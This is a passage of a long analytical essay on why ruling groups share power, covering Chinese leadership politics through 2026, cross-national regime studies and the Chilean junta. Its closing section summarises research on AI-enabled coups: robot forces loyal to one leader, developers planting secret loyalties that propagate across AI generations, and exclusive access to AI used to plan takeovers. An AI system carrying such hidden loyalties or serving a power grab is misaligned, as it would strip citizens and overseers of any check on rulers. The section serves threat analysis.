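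Votes mattered more at a party conference in November 1978. Hua had set the agenda, but the participants departed from it to demand justice for people condemned in the Cultural Revolution and to attack Wang Dongxing, by then a vice chairman of the party. Nobody on the Standing Committee seems to have expected this, and, unlike in Moscow in 1957, no marshal had forced his way in to bring it about. Chen Yun then joined the Standing Committee and took over Wang's work of reviewing old cases. This is the best evidence in this account that a larger party body could change the leadership by itself. Deng did not want it to become a habit. When the newspaper editor Hu Jiwei suggested at the legislature in 1979 that Wang should be removed as one of its chairmen, Deng was furious, because the Politburo had settled the list.

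Hua offered to resign in August 1980. That November a temporary worker named Gao Huaiming stole a gun, walked into an artillery regiment near Tianjin and said he was an emissary of a new Central Committee. The regiment's commissar called two meetings to hear him. All but one of the regimental and battalion officers there expressed support for Hua, whom Gao claimed to be defending. Deng treated the episode as a sign of trouble throughout the army and argued that the party's official account of its history must criticise Hua by name.

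If the leaders had chosen by popularity, Hua might have survived. Hu Yaobang, who replaced him as party chairman, thought the move against Hua risky and proposed several chairmen with one vote each, but Deng refused. Torigian finds that only two of the six men who sat with Hua on the Standing Committee in June 1981, Deng and Chen Yun, were clearly hostile to him. Deng won because the generals regarded him as their commander and colleagues who disagreed with him did not want to oppose him.

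Hua did not fight. In *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*, a Democracy Paradox interview, Torigian says that prominent figures urged Hua to resist, but that he decided the party had suffered enough from infighting. This may be evidence of conviction, since he gave up the highest offices in the country. But he may also have judged that he would lose, because the marshals were not going to support him and the sympathy of junior officers near Tianjin would not have helped much.

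Deng was not much more willing to share power than Mao had been. The Standing Committee rarely met in the 1980s. Torigian told Kuo that when Chen Yun asked General Secretary Zhao Ziyang why there were no meetings, Zhao answered that he was only a secretary and that Chen should ask Deng. In 1987 the Central Committee secretly agreed to refer the most important questions to Deng, although he had left the Standing Committee. He and other retired leaders removed two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao in 1989. The customs for which China later became known took hold mainly after Deng, who died in 1997, withdrew from politics.

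### What was written and what was custom

The clearest written rule was in the state constitution of 1982, which limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. But the presidency is largely ceremonial. The powerful posts are general secretary of the party and chairman of the Military Commission, and neither had a term limit. From 1993 one man usually held all three posts, so people expected him to leave the other two by the time he reached the limit on the presidency.

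A 1982 party decision set retirement ages of 65 for ministers and 60 for their deputies, but the party never published one for the Politburo. In 1997 the general secretary, Jiang Zemin, got other leaders to accept that those over 70 should retire. His rival Qiao Shi left at 72, but Jiang, at 71, stayed on as an exception. In 2002 the limit dropped to 68, and another rival, Li Ruihuan, retired at that age. The custom held for the next three congresses, and leaders could begin a new five-year term at 67 but not at 68. Jiang had used the limit against his rivals, but once officials expected it, it also applied to leaders' allies. Xi Jinping's close ally Wang Qishan left the Standing Committee in 2017 at 69.

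The party's constitution requires committees to combine collective leadership with individual responsibility, but custom decided who received which portfolio. One member of the Standing Committee was premier and ran the economy, another chaired the legislature, and others supervised propaganda, discipline or the police. Under Hu Jintao, general secretary from 2002 to 2012, the committee had nine members, and Zhou Yongkang ran the police and the courts from 2007 with little interference. This division made Hu materially dependent on his colleagues, who had no private troops but controlled large parts of the state. It also meant that members did not interfere in one another's portfolios.

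Succession rested almost entirely on custom. The Central Committee formally elects the general secretary, but senior leaders settle the choice beforehand. Deng picked Hu in 1992 to follow Jiang ten years later. Jiang gave up the party post in 2002 but kept the Military Commission until 2004. Xi joined the Standing Committee in 2007, after the party had held a straw poll of several hundred senior officials on candidates for the Politburo. In November 2012 he took over the party post and the commission together. There were only two such handovers, and Deng had arranged the first.

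### Norms, balance or weak colleagues

*Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), which the political scientist Andrew Nathan wrote just after the first handover, described norms taking hold. Jiang had served his full time in office and left roughly when the rules required. He had not chosen his own successor, and neither the army nor the retired elders had interfered. Nathan also thought that promotions were coming to depend more on merit than on faction, and that the party, the government and the legislature were developing separate roles. He concluded that these changes made the regime more durable than people had expected after the protests of 1989.

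Joseph Fewsmith disputes almost all of this in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), arguing that the institutions were never strong. In his account, every leader since Deng has tried to put his own people in the key posts, above all in the army, and the leadership looked rule-bound when no leader had succeeded. Hu Jintao shared power because Jiang's appointees surrounded him. On this view, the rules would give way once a leader had enough of his own people in those posts.

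Jiang's retirement is hard to reconcile with Fewsmith's argument. In 2002 Jiang had more followers on the new Standing Committee than Hu did, and most of the senior generals owed him their promotions. He still handed over the party, and two years later the army. If the customs had meant nothing, he could have stayed. He may have left because he could keep much of his influence without the offices and avoid a quarrel. But if he expected a quarrel over breaking the custom, the custom had some force.

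Victor Shih argues in *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) that Mao, in his last years, preferred colleagues who could not replace him. Some were radicals without a war record. Others were veterans of the Fourth Front Army, an early communist force whose leader had broken with Mao in 1935, so Mao could always hold their past against them. Torigian's evidence on the Gang of Four supports the point about the radicals. When Zhang Chunqiao, a member of the Gang, joined the Standing Committee in 1973, he asked his daughter, "Which military unit was created by me?"

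These weak partners could not hold on to power after Mao's death, and the surviving founders of the regime took over. According to Shih, the founders also preferred successors without strong followings, so by 2012 few leaders could resist a determined colleague. Xi was the son of a founder and had family friends throughout the party and the army. Shih's theory explains better than the other two why power-sharing ended so quickly. It is less helpful in explaining why power-sharing lasted as long as it did, unless leaders share power well when they are about equally weak.

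In *Factions in Nondemocracies* (2023), Patrick Francois, Francesco Trebbi and Kairong Xiao looked for a balance of power in the appointments of national and provincial officials from the end of the Deng era into Xi's presidency. They grouped officials into networks by career, chiefly those who had risen through the Communist Youth League, Hu's old organisation, and those who had risen in Shanghai, Jiang's base. Belonging to the general secretary's network improved an official's chances of promotion. But the networks also offset one another, and the top two officials in a province, the party secretary and the governor, tended not to come from the same network.

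As a hypothetical example of such a test, suppose the Youth League network supplies 30 percent of the officials qualified to run a province and the Shanghai network 20 percent. If the party ignored networks, one of them would hold both top posts in 13 percent of provinces (0.3² + 0.2²), or about four of 31. If the real number were well below four year after year, somebody would be preventing one network from holding both posts.

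This finding fits Fewsmith's account better than Nathan's, since a purely meritocratic party would have no reason to separate the networks. But it does not show what produced the balance. Each side may have been strong enough to block the other, or both may have thought it wrong for either to take everything. A weakness in the method also remains, because a man who once worked in Shanghai is not necessarily loyal to Jiang.

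### The end of the term limit

Xi broke the customs in stages, and the order matters for judging the three accounts. Between 2014 and 2016 the party expelled Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, who had been vice chairmen of the Military Commission under Hu, and courts sentenced Guo and Zhou Yongkang to life in prison for corruption. Zhou was the first former member of the Standing Committee to face such charges. Xi also replaced the army's four powerful general departments with fifteen smaller bodies that answered to the commission he chaired. In 2017 the new Standing Committee included nobody of the right age to succeed him.

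The legislature removed the presidential term limit in March 2018, by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. Everybody in the party could see the breach, and a clear rule is supposed to help colleagues act together against one. But they would have had to act against Xi, who had already spent five years replacing commanders and police chiefs. Boix and Svolik's theory predicts this. Jiang, who had far less control, had kept the custom, and Xi dropped it only after he had gained control.

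The congress of October 2022 did the same to the retirement age.

| Leader | Age in October 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Youxia | 72 | Stayed in the Politburo and became the senior vice chairman of the Military Commission |
| Xi Jinping | 69 | Began a third term as general secretary |
| Wang Yi | 69 | Joined the Politburo |
| Li Keqiang | 67 | Left the Standing Committee |
| Wang Yang | 67 | Left the Standing Committee |

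Under the old custom, the three older men would have retired and the two younger ones could have stayed. Outside observers saw all six of Xi's colleagues on the new Standing Committee as his allies. Hu Chunhua, a former Youth League leader whom many had expected to reach the top, lost his Politburo seat at 59. The balance that Francois and his co-authors had measured no longer existed at the highest level.

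### The Military Commission since 2023

The party then removed most of the generals it had appointed in 2022. The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command* lists five of the commission's seven members as removed.

| Member | Post | Position at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Expelled in September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
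| Li Shangfu | Defence minister in 2023 | Dismissed in 2023, expelled in 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Expelled in September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in 2024, expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

The defence ministry announced the expulsion of He Weidong, Miao Hua and seven other senior officers on 17 October 2025, and accused them of crimes involving very large sums of money. Officials had said nothing for months about He's absence from public events.

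Zhang Youxia's fall was more surprising. He had fought against Vietnam in 1979, and his family and Xi's had known each other since the revolution. *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes him as long seen as Xi's closest military ally. The authorities announced investigations of Zhang and Liu Zhenli in January 2026, and in late August both lost their seats on the state's Military Commission, which has the same members as the party's.

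The Politburo approved their expulsion on 21 September. The official notice, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), says investigators found that they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes for helping others win promotion. Their cases were to go to military prosecutors. The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October. Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials* lists Zhang, Liu and Ma Xingrui, another former Politburo member, among those whose expulsion the party announced. Zhang Shengmin joined the Politburo, and he and Xi are now the commission's only active members.

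The party has published no evidence for the charges, and nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi thought Zhang might do. The Free Press Journal infers from the word "cliques" that Zhang had built a network capable of challenging the chain of command, but the notice contains no such claim, and Chinese investigators often accuse fallen officials of forming cliques. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Xi acted because he felt threatened or because he felt safe enough to do without an old friend.

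The two official charges can be reconciled, because a general who sells promotions gains both money and officers who owe him their careers. If the bribery charge is true, Zhang was acquiring the kind of following that Meng and colleagues think a ruler's partner needs to defend his share of power. Xi would then have had good reason to remove him even if Zhang never planned a coup. The man who remains, Zhang Shengmin, is known for investigating officers rather than commanding troops.

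The purge has reached well beyond the commission. People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended in October, compared with the 205 and 171 elected at the 2022 congress. Illness and deaths account for some of the gap, but the gap in full members also understates the loss because alternates moved up to fill vacancies.

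It is still uncertain whether this is personal rule as defined earlier, since none of Xi's colleagues is known to have tried to remove him. The committees still meet, and Torigian told Democracy Paradox that Xi is in some ways more of an institution-builder than Deng, because Xi holds the formal offices and runs affairs through them, whereas Deng gave orders from outside them. But a committee can organise a leader's work without restraining him, and nobody on the present Standing Committee has the kind of independent following that Jiang's men had under Hu.

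### Why the party did not split

The party stayed together through all of this. In 1976 Shanghai surrendered without fighting, and in 1981 Hua left quietly. Nobody on the Central Committee openly opposed Xi's third term, and no army unit is known to have resisted the arrest of its commander. The hardest test came in 1989, when Zhao Ziyang refused to support martial law against protesters in Beijing and lost his post. General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, declined to lead his troops into the city, so the army replaced him and his men went in under other officers.

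Marxist doctrine alone cannot explain this, since the party gave up collective farming and let private business grow after 1978 without breaking apart. Belief in unity is a more likely explanation. Torigian told Kuo that Chen Yun and Xi Zhongxun, Xi Jinping's father, always supported Deng's authority, even though both worried about one-man rule. Torigian's reasons include a dread of chaos after the Cultural Revolution, a long tradition of obeying the top leader and a taboo on factions. He also mentions Deng's prestige and ties to the army, so the elders' deference did not rest on belief alone. Xi Jinping drew a similar lesson from the Soviet collapse, telling officials in December 2012 that the Soviet party fell because its members had lost their convictions and nobody stood up to resist.

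Belief among today's officials is much harder to observe. The October communiqué, published in full in Chinese in TMTPost's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), calls for more education in loyalty to the party and closer testing of members' commitment. Leaders would have less need to ask for loyalty if they could take it for granted, but Chinese communiqués have used such language for decades.

The Venetian doge's public oath helped the nobles to act together against him, whereas the Chinese taboo on factions protects the leader from his colleagues. A minister who thinks the leader has gone too far cannot safely ask a colleague for his opinion, because the conversation could itself be the offence of forming a clique. The taboo has outlasted the limits on terms and ages partly because investigators loyal to the leader punish people who organise against him. Only his colleagues could have punished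 him for staying on, and by 2018 they were in no position to do it.

Careers give most officials a reason to obey. A disappointed politician in China cannot join an opposition party, as one could in Zambia or Senegal, so a party member who leaves politics loses nearly everything. Purges also open posts for the people below. But careers explain little about obedience at the very top. By September 2026 the party had expelled five of the six generals who sat with Xi on the commission formed in 2022. In Magaloni's theory, officials should plot against a dictator who destroys their prospects on that scale, unless a plot has almost no chance of succeeding. In the example given earlier, an official with one chance in twenty of succeeding stays loyal even without hope of promotion. The absence of any visible plot on the commission suggests that its members thought their chances were about that low.

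Fear fits this evidence best for the generals, but it depends on people being willing to carry out the arrests. The men who arrest a vice chairman of the Military Commission must expect their own superiors and the rest of the army to support them. They have good reason to expect this, because they have seen the party's decisions stand in 1976, 1989 and every year since 2012. Shared belief in unity may have created that expectation in the founders' generation. Today the expectation could survive among officials who privately believe very little, as long as each thinks the others will obey.

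This expectation depends on everybody knowing whose orders count. The Politburo obeyed Mao until he died, and within a month of his death some of its members had arrested others. The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027, when Xi will be 74, and Business Today reports that he is widely expected to seek a fourth term. He has no designated successor, and the customs that produced the handovers of 2002 and 2012 have lapsed.

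## Do studies of many regimes agree with the four cases?

Historians study Venice, the Mamluk sultanate, the Soviet Union and Communist China partly because they lasted so long, which makes them a poor sample for finding out why ruling groups last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten ruling groups in a hundred survive for fifty years and nine of those ten have a council. If 81 of the 90 short-lived groups also have one, councils are equally common among survivors and non-survivors and don't explain why some groups last longer. Someone who studied only the ten survivors could not see this and might wrongly credit the council.

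In each case, force, belief and party also changed at about the same time. Within a year of Stalin's death, his successors had shot the head of the police, praised collective leadership and revived the party's committees. Xi replaced the commanders while tightening party discipline and demanding more ideological loyalty. Historians can argue about which change came first, but a single case provides only one sequence of events.

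Political scientists have tried to avoid both problems by collecting data on hundreds of regimes. Their samples usually begin in 1900 or 1946, so they provide little evidence about how a group could share power for five centuries. Most of these studies measure whether a regime survived, but a regime can survive long after its leaders have stopped sharing power.

### How dictators fall

In his 2012 book, Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders since the Second World War who lost power by unconstitutional means.

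| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the government, army or security forces removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination outside a coup | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count supports the formal theorists' premise that a dictator's own colleagues are his greatest danger. It is weaker evidence that this danger restrains him, because a threat that worked perfectly would never be carried out. In each of the 205 removals, either the leader misjudged his colleagues or they attacked him even though he had kept the bargain. The count also leaves out leaders who died in office, such as Mao, whom nobody dared to remove, and leaders who retired when rules or custom required it, such as Jiang Zemin.

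Joan Timoneda and his co-authors studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that leaders' personal power rises quickly after a failed coup. The leader learns which colleagues are dangerous and has an opportunity to remove them. In Libya, for example, Muammar Gaddafi ruled from 1969 with a council of twelve officers. After some of them plotted against him in 1975, only five remained, and none was in a position to oppose him.

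This is one of the few statistical results that partly separate force from belief. A regime's doctrine hardly changes in the month after a coup attempt, but the leader's control of the army may change completely. A failed coup also gives him a public excuse for arrests, which could explain the result without any change in the balance of force. As a check, the study also examined failed assassination attempts by outsiders, which provide a similar excuse but do not reveal disloyal colleagues. These did not produce the same jump. However, officers who have just seen a coup fail may change their minds about whom they ought to obey, and the data cannot measure that.

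### Parties, armies and personal rulers

Barbara Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, sorted dictatorships by whether a party, the military or one man controlled policy and appointments. Military regimes lasted roughly 9 years on average, personal ones 15, and single-party ones 23, excluding those that depended on foreign armies. Magaloni also found that party regimes outlasted military ones between 1950 and 2000.

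Geddes explains the difference by what the members want. Officers care about keeping the army united, and they can return to the barracks with their careers intact, so a serious quarrel may lead them to give up government. Party politicians have nowhere comparable to go, and even a losing faction is better off staying in office with its rivals. Magaloni assumes instead that all dictators want the same thing, to stay in power and enjoy its rewards, and that parties are better at making dictators' promises credible. Both explanations predict that parties last longer, so we can't tell from the averages which is right.

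If separate forces were enough to keep a group in office, juntas should last longer than they do. But a junta that hands over to elected civilians ends its regime even though no member has come to dominate the others. Similarly, Magaloni argues that multiparty elections strengthen a ruling party in its bargaining with the dictator, yet she finds that multiparty regimes did not last as long as single-party ones. An arrangement that protects the leader's colleagues may therefore shorten the life of the regime.

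Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz later measured power-sharing more directly in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), rating how far each dictator since 1946 had concentrated power in his own hands. They argue that this depends largely on how disciplined the group was before it seized power. A leader can bargain separately with the factions of a divided army, but a disciplined army or an established party can threaten him as a single body. They find that power became more concentrated where the group had been divided.

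Two groups with the same number of guns can therefore end up under different kinds of rule. This is evidence against a theory based only on weapons, but it doesn't show what produced the discipline. Officers may obey because they fear punishment, because they have trained together or because they believe in the hierarchy. The rating also combines several kinds of control, including whether the leader personally controls the security service and whether the party's top committee merely approves his decisions. A single score can't show whether he gained control of the security service before the committee, and that order matters for separating the effects of force from those of party institutions.

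Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that fixed regime labels hide the gradual concentration of power. Studies of regime survival usually treat the Soviet Union, for example, as one continuous party regime from 1917 to 1991, although its leading members could remove Khrushchev but not Stalin.

Another approach is to measure how many social groups a regime depends on. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, summarise a study of democracies and autocracies from 1789 to 2020 that Knutsen published with other colleagues in 2025. The study counts the groups whose withdrawal of support would make the regime substantially more likely to lose power. An otherwise average regime with one such group had about a 10 percent chance of breaking down within a year, compared with less than 4 percent for one with ten or more. If those risks stayed constant,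 about 4 percent of regimes with one group would last thirty years, compared with at least 29 percent of those with ten or more.

The pattern also holds among autocracies alone, but we can learn little from it about relations at the top. A farmers' association, for example, can help keep a regime in office without having any say in whether the president respects his ministers. Larger coalitions reduced the risk of popular uprisings but did not clearly reduce the risk of military coups, or of self-coups, in which a leader abolishes the limits on his own power. Kiflemariam and Knutsen conclude that narrow coalitions are more exposed to coups, but the result on coalition size doesn't support this.

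### When rules tie a leader's hands

Anne Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) covers 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010. Meng looks at term limits, written succession procedures and cabinet appointments, especially of vice-presidents and defence ministers, because these can give other politicians access to the state, which she thinks a real constraint on a leader requires. If the constitution names the vice-president as successor, he knows when his turn will come, and other politicians have a reason to support him.

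Meng finds that leaders who began in a weak position faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer if they accepted such limits. She compares weak leaders with other weak leaders, so the result does not simply reflect strong leaders surviving longer. But weak leaders did not adopt these limits at random. A president who already trusts his comrades will more easily appoint one as defence minister, and that trust may be what prevents the coup. Her data measure posts and rules, so they can show that a rule worked alongside a shift in power, but not whether anyone thought breaking it was wrong.

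In a separate study, Meng found that most ruling parties did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader. The Soviet and Chinese parties both did, so an account of party institutions based on those two will exaggerate how strong ruling parties usually are.

### Regimes born in war

Regimes founded by revolution have lasted much longer than other authoritarian regimes. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) compares the two groups from 1900 to 2015. It counts a revolution only if a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the old regime by force, the state collapses or changes fundamentally, and the new rulers try to remake society. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) identifies eighteen such regimes among the 355 autocracies in its main data. Of the revolutionary regimes, 71 percent survived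 for thirty years, compared with 19 percent of the others. The revolutionary regimes' yearly risk of collapse was about a fifth of the others'.

The main data omit regimes that fell before the end of their first calendar year, so to guard against the selection problem the authors also checked 219 autocratic leaders who had held power for less than a year. They found two short-lived revolutionary governments, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, which brought the total to twenty. The 71 percent appears to leave these out. With them included, thirteen of the twenty regimes, or 65 percent, have now reached thirty years. This is still more than three times the figure for the other regimes, though that figure also leaves out regimes that collapsed in their first months.

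The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Levitsky and Way think that a revolutionary government's radical measures provoke a war, and that the war unites its leadership, makes its army loyal and destroys rival organisations. But seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war, which leaves only three for comparison. War might also have destroyed the weaker governments, as in Cambodia and Afghanistan, and left those that were already strong. War would then seem to have strengthened the survivors even if it had not.

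Party rule also overlaps with revolution. Lachapelle and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.345 between revolutionary origins and party rule, but nearly all revolutionary regimes may still have had ruling parties. If one observation in ten came from a revolutionary regime, half came from party regimes, and every revolutionary regime had a ruling party, the correlation would be only 0.33. Lachapelle and colleagues can still compare party regimes with and without revolutionary origins, and they find that the revolutionary ones were less than half as likely to collapse in a given year. They cannot easily compare revolutionary regimes with and without parties, because few have gone without one for long. Iran's regime has survived without a ruling party since 1987. Cuba's survived six years without a Communist Party after Fidel Castro's victory, and then a decade in which the party barely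 functioned.

Ideology matters in this account mainly at the start, when new rulers with weak armies seized property or tried to spread revolution abroad, risks that cautious men interested only in power would have avoided. Afterwards belief and force are almost impossible to separate, because the same people ran the party and the army. In *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2025) explain that the doctrine of Marxist rebels during the Cold War called for closely integrated political and military organisations. If so, belief helped to create the force, and a statistical model that treats the two as rival explanations will be misleading.

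Levitsky and Way call a leadership cohesive if its members rarely defect to the opposition, even in a crisis. This definition creates a larger problem for the question of power-sharing. They treat the purges of Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot as signs of cohesion because so many victims died without the party splitting. Leon Trotsky despised Stalin and had great prestige as a war leader, but he and other dissidents would not form a rival party while they thought foreign enemies threatened the revolution. Their loyalty helped the regime survive and helped Stalin become its sole ruler.

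Meng and Paine come closer to measuring power-sharing. Using data on African regimes from 1960 to 2017, they find that regimes founded by rebels rarely broke down and had fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes. Rebel leaders were also more likely to appoint a defence minister instead of keeping the post, and the minister was usually a senior comrade from the war. Meng and Paine attribute this to the trust built during the war.

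The same pattern could arise in other ways. The leader may have appointed a comrade because thousands of former guerrillas would have objected otherwise. Coups may have been rare because the rebels had replaced the old army, leaving no rival officers to attempt one. The leader and minister may also have shared a cause. Appointment lists and coup counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

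Individual cases suggest that a shared history does not always keep leaders together. In Algeria in 1965, the defence minister, Houari Boumédiène, who had commanded the independence movement's army on the frontiers, overthrew President Ahmed Ben Bella. The regime continued, so a study of regime breakdown would not count this as a failure. In Eritrea in 2001, President Isaias Afwerki arrested eleven senior officials who had called for the party's governing bodies to meet and for the constitution to take effect. They included some of his closest comrades from thirty years of war, and he has held them without trial. No army unit rescued them. The Eritrean regime is still in power, but its leading members no longer share that power.

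A better test of belief would compare rebels who fought similar wars for different reasons. Kai Thaler's *When Rebels Win* (2025) attempts this for Nicaragua, Liberia and Uganda. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Why some rebel victories build states — and others break them*, Thaler asks how far each movement wanted to transform society and whether it meant to benefit the whole population or a small faction. He argues that these aims shaped how the rebels disciplined their fighters and later governed, even where natural resources or foreign support were available. This is good evidence that material incentives do not explain everything, but it comes mainly from three countries and concerns how rebels built a state more than how they treated one another. Uganda's Yoweri Museveni took power with a disciplined movement in 1986 and has been president ever since.

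### The Chilean junta

Chile is the clearest modern case in which separate forces worked together with a rule. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* names the four commanders who took control: General Augusto Pinochet of the army, Admiral José Toribio Merino of the navy, General Gustavo Leigh of the air force and the head of the Carabineros, the national police. They soon dropped plans to rotate the presidency, and Pinochet became president in December 1974, which made it look as if one man now ruled.

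In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, the political scientist Robert Barros disputes both this and the common view that rules cannot bind autocrats because autocrats can always escape them. A decree of June 1974 gave Pinochet executive power but required the junta to pass laws unanimously, which let any commander block a law. Each commander also ran his own service, so Pinochet could not fill the navy with admirals loyal to himself.

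Merino's ships and his veto made each other more useful. Pinochet could have ignored a civilian minister's veto by dismissing the minister. If Merino had commanded ships but had no veto, he could have done little about a decree he disliked except accept it or threaten a civil war. The veto meant he could refuse to sign a law on pensions without anyone having to consider moving troops.

The arrangement did not always hold. In January 1978 Pinochet held a referendum on his leadership over the objections of Leigh and Merino. Leigh kept criticising him and told an Italian newspaper that the country needed a timetable for returning to civilian rule. On 24 July the other three junta members declared Leigh unfit and dismissed him, while army units stood ready near air force bases. Most of the air force's generals left with him.

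Leigh's veto could not save him, because three commanders had combined against him and the army was the largest service. But Pinochet needed Merino and the police chief to sign the dismissal, and he did not take over the air force. General Fernando Matthei, an air force officer, received Leigh's seat and veto. In the theorists' terms, the coalition removed a member without letting the leader take his power.

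The junta had also begun to write a constitution. Barros (2009), in *Constitutionalization without Transition*, explains that its members issued some constitutional acts in 1976 to quiet foreign critics without giving up power. The acts started a serious argument inside the government about how long military rule should continue, which ended only with the constitution of 1980. That constitution made Pinochet president for eight years from March 1981, with the junta as the legislature. The four commanders were then to propose one candidate for the next term, whom voters would accept or reject, and they chose Pinochet.

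Pinochet lost the vote on 5 October 1988 by about 44 percent to 56. The government was slow to publish the results that night. As Matthei arrived at the presidential palace for a commanders' meeting, he told reporters that "No" had won. By Matthei's later account, Pinochet then asked the commanders to sign a document giving him emergency powers, and they refused. The next evening Pinochet appeared on television in uniform, after a month of wearing civilian clothes. Barros (2009), in *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile*, quotes him insisting that only the choice of president had been at stake, and that the constitution and its timetable still stood. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990.

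Matthei's remark to the reporters served the purpose of a clear rule by letting every officer know that refusing to accept the result would be a breach. The commanders could refuse Pinochet's request because none of them depended on him for their positions. They may also have felt bound by a constitution they had helped to write, but they had selfish reasons to keep it, since it protected the independence of the armed services and promised them a strong position under an elected government. Pinochet also gave up fairly little by keeping the rule, as he stayed on as commander of the army until 1998. The case therefore shows a rule and separate forces restraining a leader together, but not how much the rule would have achieved alone.

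In neighbouring Argentina, the army, navy and air force also shared power under a written statute, from 1976 to 1983. The commanders replaced one president, General Roberto Viola, in December 1981, and no officer came to dominate the others. The regime collapsed after losing the Falklands War in 1982. Sharing power among separate forces under a statute helped to prevent personal rule in both countries. Chile's military government lasted more than twice as long as Argentina's, but Argentina's defeat may explain more of that difference than the two statutes do.

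## Which material ties would automation remove?

Admiral Merino could refuse Pinochet because Chile's sailors obeyed Merino. If robots crewed the ships, he could refuse only as long as the robots took his orders, and whoever controlled their software could change that overnight. Automation could weaken other forms of material dependence in the same way, by replacing soldiers, police, officials and workers, who can refuse to work, with AI systems and robots that might not refuse.

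### Soldiers, police and their commanders

A ruler needs soldiers and police who will obey orders to arrest a minister or fire on a crowd, and he needs commanders because he cannot direct a hundred thousand men himself. Either group can refuse, as the KGB's special forces refused the Soviet coup plotters in August 1991.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check. They consider systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would outdo the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. With such systems, a small group or even one person could stage a coup without persuading any soldiers to join.

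They name three risk factors. First, a leader might make an AI workforce loyal to himself alone. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has some grounds to argue that military robots should obey him, and the designers may never settle what the robots should do when he orders something illegal. Second, developers might build secret loyalties into AI systems. If AI systems already did a company's research, its head could tell them to give the next generation a hidden loyalty to him, and each generation would pass it on until it reached the army's robots. Third, a few officials or executives might have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a takeover, hack into other people's computers or design weapons that nobody else has.

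A takeover might not need a fully automated army, but a leader with a few hundred robots would still have to worry about what the human regiments would do. Davidson and colleagues point out that sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Those coups succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene.

Suppose five garrisons surround a capital. Each is as likely to side with the leader's colleagues as with him, and the colleagues need three of them to remove him. If the garrisons decide independently, a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success. If the leader replaces one garrison with machines that always obey him, the chance falls to about 31 percent. With two it falls to 12.5 percent, and with three to zero.

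In the earlier arithmetic, a leader who held 0.4 and could grab another 0.2 kept the bargain only if the chance of detection times the chance of a successful rebellion was above one third. One automated garrison can be enough to end the bargain, even if his colleagues are certain to notice the grab. If the garrison cuts their chance of success to 0.2, the grab is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to him, more than the 0.4 he already has.

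A weak threat can deter small thefts without deterring the seizure of everything. With the same 0.2 chance of failure, trying to take an extra 0.05 is worth 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 to the leader, less than the 0.40 he already holds, while trying to take everything is worth 0.8. His colleagues might watch him behave well for years and then lose everything at once. This assumes that they would fight no harder over the whole state than over a small share, which is probably wrong, but fighting harder helps them little if the machines stay under his control.

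Garrison commanders are harder to overcome when they act together. If all the human garrisons follow the same signal, such as a vote of the ruling council, they change sides together or not at all. A rebellion then keeps its even chance of success until the leader has automated three garrisons out of five. The safety of the leader's colleagues would depend on how far automation had gone and on whether the remaining officers would act together.

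*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the argument to existing dictatorships. Even a dictator now relies on supporters who run the state and put down uprisings, and who can abandon or overthrow him. If AI systems that followed his commands did this work, he would no longer need those supporters. Davidson and colleagues add that a coup leader could later replace the allies who had helped him.

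### Officials and informants

Rulers need officials to collect taxes, keep records, carry out decisions and report what is happening. Regional party secretaries had power over the leaders in Moscow partly because the leaders could not check their reports, as the Ryazan meat fraud showed. An automated administration that compared slaughterhouse records with satellite pictures of the herds might have caught the fraud in weeks. The secretaries would still have had their votes in the Central Committee, but the leaders would have had less reason to accommodate them.

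*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, describes how people could lose influence over their societies without any sudden seizure of power. It explains the attraction of automation by observing that AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not take bribes, build independent power bases or oppose a policy out of personal conviction. Soviet regional secretaries could do all three.

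An automated surveillance system gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score justifies an arrest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that a low threshold punishes harmless people and creates a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. It attributes cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening in China to this problem. Rulers who rely on human informants face the same problem.

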